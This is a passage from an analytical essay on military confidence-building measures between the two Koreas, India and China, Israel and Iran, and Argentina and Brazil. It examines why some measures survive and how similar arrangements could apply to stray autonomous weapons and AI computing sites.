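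### The Koreas

The defence ministers of North and South Korea signed a military agreement in Pyongyang on 19 September 2018, with Kim Jong Un and President Moon Jae-in present. According to The Standard's *South Korea to restore pact curbing military activity on North Korean border*, the agreement banned artillery drills and field training within 5 km of the Military Demarcation Line, the land boundary left by the Korean War. The two sides also agreed to cover the barrels of their naval guns and coastal artillery along the sea boundary.

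The agreement also set no-fly zones that differed by type of aircraft. Drones had to stay 15 km from the line in the east and 10 km in the west, while aeroplanes had to stay 40 km away in the east and 20 km in the west. This is a precedent for rivals agreeing to distance limits on drones. Each side also closed 11 guard posts, and in December 2018 soldiers from both sides walked across the line to inspect the other's closures.

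The political reason for the agreement soon disappeared. Kim's summit with President Trump in Hanoi failed in February 2019, and according to *Lee Jae-myung's Inter-Korean Policy* (Pietrewicz, 2026), North Korea concluded that talking to the South would not help it reach a deal with the United States. It also came to see closer ties with a democratic neighbour as a threat to its own system.

The agreement collapsed over three days in November 2023. North Korea launched a spy satellite on the 21st, South Korea suspended the no-fly zones on the 22nd, and North Korea announced on the 23rd that it was no longer bound by any of the agreement, as The Asia Business Daily reported. A South Korean official said the zones had limited the South's surveillance while the North was acquiring satellites to watch the South, according to the newspaper's *Partial Suspension of Military Agreement Effectiveness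 Starting Today at 3 PM*. The complaint was fair, because South Korea and its American ally had much better reconnaissance aircraft and the zones therefore restricted their surveillance more. South Korea suspended the rest of the agreement in June 2024, after North Korea had sent hundreds of balloons full of rubbish across the border.

*Hotlines between Two Koreas* (Boo and Moon, 2021) counts 50 telephone lines opened between North and South Korea since 1971. North Korea cut them off seven times, for about 12 years in all, or roughly a quarter of the period. It usually did so to show anger, for instance over sanctions or a UN resolution on human rights.

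North Korea again stopped answering South Korea's military calls on 7 April 2023. Until then the two militaries had called each other every day at 9 a.m. and 4 p.m., according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Unreachable for Four Days... Government Weighs Unilateral Communication Blockade*. If South Korea has kept to that schedule, more than 2,600 military calls had gone unanswered by early December 2026. North Korea has been more willing to use a separate line to the UN Command, the American-led body that oversees the armistice from the southern side. In October 2024 it announced over that line that it was about to fortify the border, to avoid a misunderstanding. It evidently sees some value in warnings, even when it refuses to talk to Seoul.

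President Lee Jae Myung promised in August 2025 to restore the 2018 agreement. That November his government offered North Korea military talks about where the demarcation line runs, but it had received no reply a month later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Holds Workshop to Prepare for Resumption of Inter-Korean Military Talks*.

Private drone flights then prompted an exchange between the two governments. *Seoul seeks to revive inter-Korean no-fly zone* (Ji, 2026) reported that three South Korean civilians had flown drones into the North four times between September 2025 and January 2026, and that two of the aircraft crashed there. The South's unification minister expressed regret and proposed restoring the no-fly zones. Kim Jong-un's sister, Kim Yo-jong, called the regret "a relatively common-sense response". The exchange took place entirely in public statements, more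 than a month after the last flight, but it may have eased tensions slightly.

It led no further. The United States had not agreed to restore the inter-Korean no-fly zones, which would have restricted its own reconnaissance flights (Financial News, *U.S. has not agreed to restoring inter-Korean no-fly zone*, 2026). Work on the plan, including talks with the UN Command, had reportedly stopped in March (The Asia Business Daily, *Government Reaffirms Unchanged Stance on September 19 Military Agreement Restoration*). In August Trump shortened the annual American–South Korean exercise because of the message it sent to North Korea (Davenport, *Trump Scales Back U.S.-South Korean Military Exercises*, 2026).

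On 21 September 2026 a mine injured three South Korean soldiers inside the demilitarised zone. South Korea and the UN Command concluded that North Korean troops had deliberately planted it south of the demarcation line. North Korea called the incident a "farce" fabricated by the South (Xinhua, *S. Korea sends letter to UN Security Council over DMZ mine blast*, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for military communications to resume (The Korea Times, *UN chief calls for restoration of inter-Korean communication channels amid DMZ tensions*, 2026). A retired South Korean general who once negotiated with the North argued that the two sides no longer have an agreed line (Park, *Seoul must defend its understanding of border with North Korea, ex-general says*, 2026). Even President Lee's government is keeping the word "enemy" for the North's regime and army in its next defence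 white paper (Hwang, *Why Lee is keeping North Korea’s ‘enemy’ label despite his peace push*, 2026).

### India and China

India and China fought a war in 1962 over their Himalayan border and have never agreed where it runs. Their armies face each other across the Line of Actual Control, which is about 3,500 km long by India's count. The two countries have signed four agreements meant to prevent fighting there.

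| Year | Main terms |
| --- | --- |
| 1993 | Respect the line, pull back if warned, keep forces near it to a minimum, and settle notices and limits for exercises later |
| 1996 | No shooting or explosions within 2 km of the line; limits on exercises and combat aircraft |
| 2005 | Soldiers who come face to face must stop, refrain from force and return to their bases |
| 2013 | No tailing of patrols in disputed areas; a right to ask for an explanation; an optional hotline between military headquarters |

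All four depend on a line that the two governments draw differently. The *Agreement on the Maintenance of Peace along the Line of Actual Control* (1993, reproduced by the Stimson Center) provides for joint checks of disputed stretches "when necessary" and leaves verification to later talks. The two sides exchanged maps of the middle sector in 2000, but the effort stalled when they turned to the western sector. A patrol could therefore cross the line as the other army understood it without crossing the line as its own army did.

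On the night of 15 June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley with their hands, rocks and sticks. Liu reported in the South China Morning Post that 20 Indians died and 76 were injured. China later acknowledged four deaths. Nobody fired a gun, which Liu attributes to the 1996 agreement. The Indian government also said that its soldiers were armed but did not fire because they were following the 1996 and 2005 agreements.

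That explanation is some of the best evidence that a CBM changed how soldiers fought. But the 1996 agreement also barred each side from using its forces to attack the other, and the Indian news site Firstpost argued that the deaths suggested either a different reading of that promise or complete disregard for it. The men at Galwan broke this much broader rule even while they followed the one about guns. Chinese troops reportedly brought clubs studded with nails, which the 2 km rule didn't cover.

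The rule about guns then also weakened. Indian commanders reportedly received more freedom to open fire, and that September each army accused the other of firing warning shots, the first shots on the line in 45 years. Both sides sent tens of thousands of extra troops, then separated their forces one area at a time until 21 October 2024, when India announced an arrangement for patrols in the last two contested areas, Depsang and Demchok. The governments have not published the arrangement. As far as is publicly known, it was still holding in late 2026, though the two countries continued to disagree about where the line runs.

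Some of the 2013 terms would suit AI incidents well. The *Inter-State Border Defence Cooperation Agreement between India and China* (2013), listed in the PA-X database of peace agreements, calls for each side to help find people or "aerial vehicles" that may have crossed the line. It also gives either side the right to ask the other for clarification if it sees something doubtful in a disputed area.

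India used roughly this procedure in December 2017, when it lost control of a surveillance drone near Sikkim. It told Chinese border officers that the drone had a technical fault and asked them to locate it. China still protested publicly that India had violated its airspace, but the incident did not escalate. India gave this notice a few months after the two armies had ended a ten-week standoff at Doklam, in the same part of the Himalayas.

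### Israel and Iran

Israel and Iran had no direct confidence-building measure when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, or when the United States joined the attacks nine days later. Iran had cut diplomatic relations in 1979 and does not recognise Israel. In the early 1990s Israel and several Arab governments drafted measures covering incidents at sea and notice of military exercises. Iran took no part in those talks, which broke down in 1995, largely over Israel's nuclear programme.

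Iran and its opponents still arranged some restraint through other governments. Iran sent a warning before it fired missiles at an American base in Qatar on 23 June 2025, and Trump publicly thanked Iran for it. In January 2026 newspapers reported that Israel and Iran had used Russia to assure each other that neither would strike first. If the reports were right, those assurances held for about two months. Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February and struck nuclear sites again in the war that followed.

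A written agreement might not have done any better, because Israel and Iran lacked the shared interest that had brought India and Pakistan together in the 1980s. Pakistan could retaliate against Indian reactors, so both countries had something to gain from leaving such sites alone. Israel considered Iran's nuclear programme a threat to its existence and thought it could destroy much of the programme and bear the consequences. A promise not to attack would have required Israel to give up the military option it was preparing.

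In September 2025 Iran asked the IAEA's member states to condemn attacks on nuclear facilities under the agency's inspection, but withdrew the proposal after American pressure. As of late 2026, no direct confidence-building measure between Israel and Iran is publicly known.

### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil were both developing nuclear technology under military rule. They refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair to countries without nuclear weapons, and each suspected the other of wanting them. But they had not fought a war since the nineteenth century, and in 1979 they settled their main quarrel, over hydroelectric dams on the Paraná river.

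Argentina and Brazil began with diplomatic courtesies. In November 1983 Argentina privately told Brazil's president that it could enrich uranium, before it announced this publicly. Brazil gave Argentina the same advance notice in 1987, when both countries had civilian presidents. In July 1987 Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina took José Sarney of Brazil to the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which no international inspector had seen. In April 1988 Sarney showed Alfonsín the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Aramar.

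Presidents touring a nuclear plant cannot measure how much uranium it produces. Technical staff from Argentina and Brazil had been meeting in a joint working group since 1985, and in 1990 the two governments agreed on a common system of accounting for nuclear material. In July 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, to run it. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. In December 1991 the two countries signed a further agreement with the IAEA so that international inspectors could check as well.

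Argentina and Brazil could inspect each other's nuclear sites because neither had a bomb. An inspector in Brazil checks for missing uranium and has no warheads to find. An Indian inspector in Pakistan might learn how many weapons Pakistan had and where to strike them, so Pakistan would be giving up secrecy that its deterrent depends on.

No military crisis has tested ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency. Its difficulties have involved commercial and naval secrets. In 2004 Brazil hid its centrifuges at Resende from IAEA inspectors behind panels, and Brazil and the IAEA agreed on a way for inspectors to track the uranium without fully seeing the machines. Brazil is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine, which raises the question of how to account for fuel on a secret vessel. The inspections have continued even though Presidents Javier Milei of Argentina and Luiz Inácio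 Lula da Silva of Brazil have been on bad terms since 2023.

### What the survivors have in common

The table compares six measures on four possible reasons for survival. The judgements are rough, and six cases are too few to settle much.

| Measure | Cheap to keep? | Reveals little? | Fixed times? | Apart from political talks? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India–Pakistan site lists | Yes | Yes | Yes, every 1 January | Yes | Exchanged every year since 1992 |
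| India–Pakistan expert talks | Yes | Partly | No | No | None since 2012 |
| Korean agreement of 2018 | No | Partly | No | No | Collapsed in 2023–24 |
| Inter-Korean military calls | Yes | Yes | Yes, twice a day | No | Unanswered since April 2023 |
| India–China ban on shooting | Fairly | Yes | Not needed | Mostly | Held at Galwan, weakened afterwards |
| Argentina–Brazil inspections | No | No | Yes | Yes, through their own agency | Still running |

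Low cost and limited disclosure can't fully explain why some agreements last. The calls between North and South Korea cost almost nothing and revealed almost nothing, yet North Korea stopped answering them. The arrangement between Argentina and Brazil has lasted 35 years, even though both countries reveal a great deal and fund a permanent agency.

A fixed schedule helps prevent the kind of neglect that ended the India–Pakistan expert talks, but it does not help when a government wants to stop. North Korea stopped answering the telephone even though the calls came at set times.

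Separation from political dialogue fits the table best, but this explanation risks being circular, since a measure can look non-political simply because nobody has yet used it to make a political point. It helps to ask what a government gains by stopping a measure. North Korea had no embassy in Seoul to close and hardly any trade left to suspend, so the hotline was one of the few things it could still cut off. India and Pakistan had plenty of other ways to show anger in April and May 2025, such as closing their airspace and stopping trade, so they could look tough at home without touching the nuclear lists.

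Outside influence has both helped and hindered such agreements. The United States encouraged India and Pakistan to negotiate in the 1980s and pressed Argentina and Brazil to accept inspections, but its reluctance held up the revival of the Korean no-fly zones. There is no public sign that anyone has to press India and Pakistan to exchange their lists of nuclear facilities each January. Both want other governments to regard them as responsible nuclear powers, which may have a similar effect to outside pressure.

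The list exchange probably survives for several reasons. It is vague and requires little of either side, so neither army has a strong reason to object. The fixed date and routine handover keep officials from forgetting it. A refusal would also be more alarming than an unanswered telephone call, because it would suggest that nuclear sites were targets again.

Some qualities that experts often recommend appear to matter less for how long an agreement lasts. The Stimson Center memo scores the India–Pakistan measures on nine tests, including monitoring, a review mechanism and irreversibility (how hard it is to back out). The list exchange fails these three tests but is still the most regular of the measures. Monitoring might make the lists more accurate, but it would also make the exchange more expensive and intrusive, which could cause it to end sooner.

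### Do these measures reduce risk?

Sceptics argue that confidence-building measures only reflect the state of relations, because governments sign them when relations have already improved and drop them when relations worsen. The dates fit this fairly well. India and Pakistan reached three of their nuclear agreements during the talks of 2004–07, and the Koreas signed theirs in a year of summits. Of the four scholars Dalton discussed, Arka Biswas thought the South Asian measures had done little to reduce tension because they did not address the link between conventional and nuclear war, while Sitara Noor thought they had made unintended escalation less likely.

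The lists and the India–China ban on shooting are the best evidence against the sceptics. If the lists merely recorded good relations, India and Pakistan would have stopped exchanging them in 2002 or 2026. At Galwan, relations had broken down completely, yet soldiers still followed one of the rules, the ban on shooting. The Korean agreement fits the sceptics' view much better.

Boo and Moon describe a case where a hotline message may have prevented a larger fight. On 29 June 2002, a North Korean patrol boat attacked a South Korean one, and the clash killed six South Korean sailors and 13 North Koreans. North Korea quickly sent a message over the hotline between the two countries' intelligence services, blaming local commanders and expressing regret. The fighting did not spread, and Boo and Moon call such communication vital. Their account relies on the memoir of Lim Dong-won, who had helped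 set up the hotline and had reason to value it. South Korea had other reasons for restraint, since it was pursuing better relations with the North and co-hosting the football World Cup, whose final was the next day.

Boo and Moon are less convincing about September 2020, when North Korean sailors shot a South Korean official who had drifted into their waters. They think a working communication line could have prevented his death. It would have given South Korea a chance to ask for him back, but the sailors already knew who he was when they killed him.

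In "Scraps of Paper?" (2003), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna tested the sceptics' argument on ceasefires between states. She compared how long peace lasted after different agreements, allowing for other influences such as how decisive and deadly the war had been. Peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. Helpful features included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions for settling disputes. India and Pakistan's nuclear agreements have none of these features, so the finding is stronger evidence for agreements in general than for theirs.

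The absence of nuclear war doesn't show whether CBMs reduce the risk. India and Pakistan have had about six serious crises since 1998, and none became nuclear. Suppose each crisis carries a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war without CBMs and a 5 per cent chance with them. All six would end without nuclear war 53 per cent of the time without the measures (0.9⁶) and 74 per cent of the time with them (0.95⁶). Six safe crises would therefore be weak evidence that CBMs work, even if they halved the risk each time. As with the non-attack pledge, better evidence would have to come from military records that both governments keep secret.

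### Whether they encourage risk-taking

Critics also charge that safety measures make governments bolder, because a leader who trusts a hotline to stop a fight may be more willing to start one. Pakistan's operation at Kargil was under way when its prime minister signed promises of restraint at Lahore. In May 2025, India's director general of military operations tried to explain the opening strikes to his Pakistani counterpart soon after they landed. A critic could argue that the prospect of such a call made the strikes look more controllable than they were.

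Dalton describes a narrower version of the problem, a moral hazard for India. Some analysts want "firebreaks" to stop a terrorist attack from leading to a conventional war. If India promised not to respond with military force, groups based in Pakistan could attack it at less risk to Pakistan. Dalton thinks Indian leaders would be negligent to agree without a record of Pakistani action against those groups. This is a good reason for caution about promises that remove a penalty, but it has little bearing on missile-test notices, which don't change the penalty for a deliberate attack.

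A hotline that makes rivals bolder does net harm only if it causes enough extra crises to outweigh the lower risk in each one. Suppose two rivals have two crises a decade, each with a 4 per cent chance of becoming a major war, and a hotline halves that chance. They would then need to have more than four crises a decade for the hotline to increase the overall risk of war. There is no good evidence that any hotline has doubled the number of crises. In South Asia, nuclear weapons themselves are more likely than a hotline to make the rivals bolder, because each side may expect the other to fear escalation.

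With AI, the risk-taking could take the form of carelessness. An army that can excuse a stray drone with a short message may field drones it has not tested properly. This carelessness may be limited, because a notice can lower the chance of retaliation and still embarrass the sender. When India sent China such a notice in 2017, China accepted the information but protested anyway.

### Which conditions an AI measure could meet

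Notifying a rival that an automated weapon has gone astray would be easy and could reveal very little. A promise not to attack compute sites would require an army to give up more, and Israel's position before June 2025 shows that such a promise has little chance once one side sees a large military gain in attacking.

Incident notices cannot have a fixed date because incidents are unpredictable, but India and Pakistan could exchange the names and numbers of duty officers every 1 January and send a test message the same morning. This is only an illustration, and neither government has proposed it. The exchange would need a separate document so that a quarrel over AI did not endanger the nuclear lists. The Korean calls suggest that a regular test will reveal when a government has stopped answering but will not make it respond.

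AI would be harder to keep apart from politics than nuclear lists, which concern only a few officials. It also involves trade, export controls and large companies, and the American–Chinese talks of 2024 drifted into such subjects. A procedure limited to stray weapons and forged orders would have a better chance, particularly if military duty officers ran it. A working incident channel between Washington and Beijing could encourage India and Pakistan to copy it, but so far it is only a plan.

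The Himalayan agreements rested on a line that the two sides had not settled, so each army could break them while claiming to comply. An agreement that restricts "AI" could have the same problem if the two sides have not settled what the term covers. This is another reason to prefer distance limits for uncrewed aircraft, provided that both sides use the same map.

Argentina and Brazil also benefited from starting before either had a weapon to hide. India and Pakistan are too late to do the same with military drones, but probably not with civilian computing. If engineers visited one civilian computing centre in each country, they would see little of military value, and the two sides could learn, before their armies start using such centres, what they are able to check.
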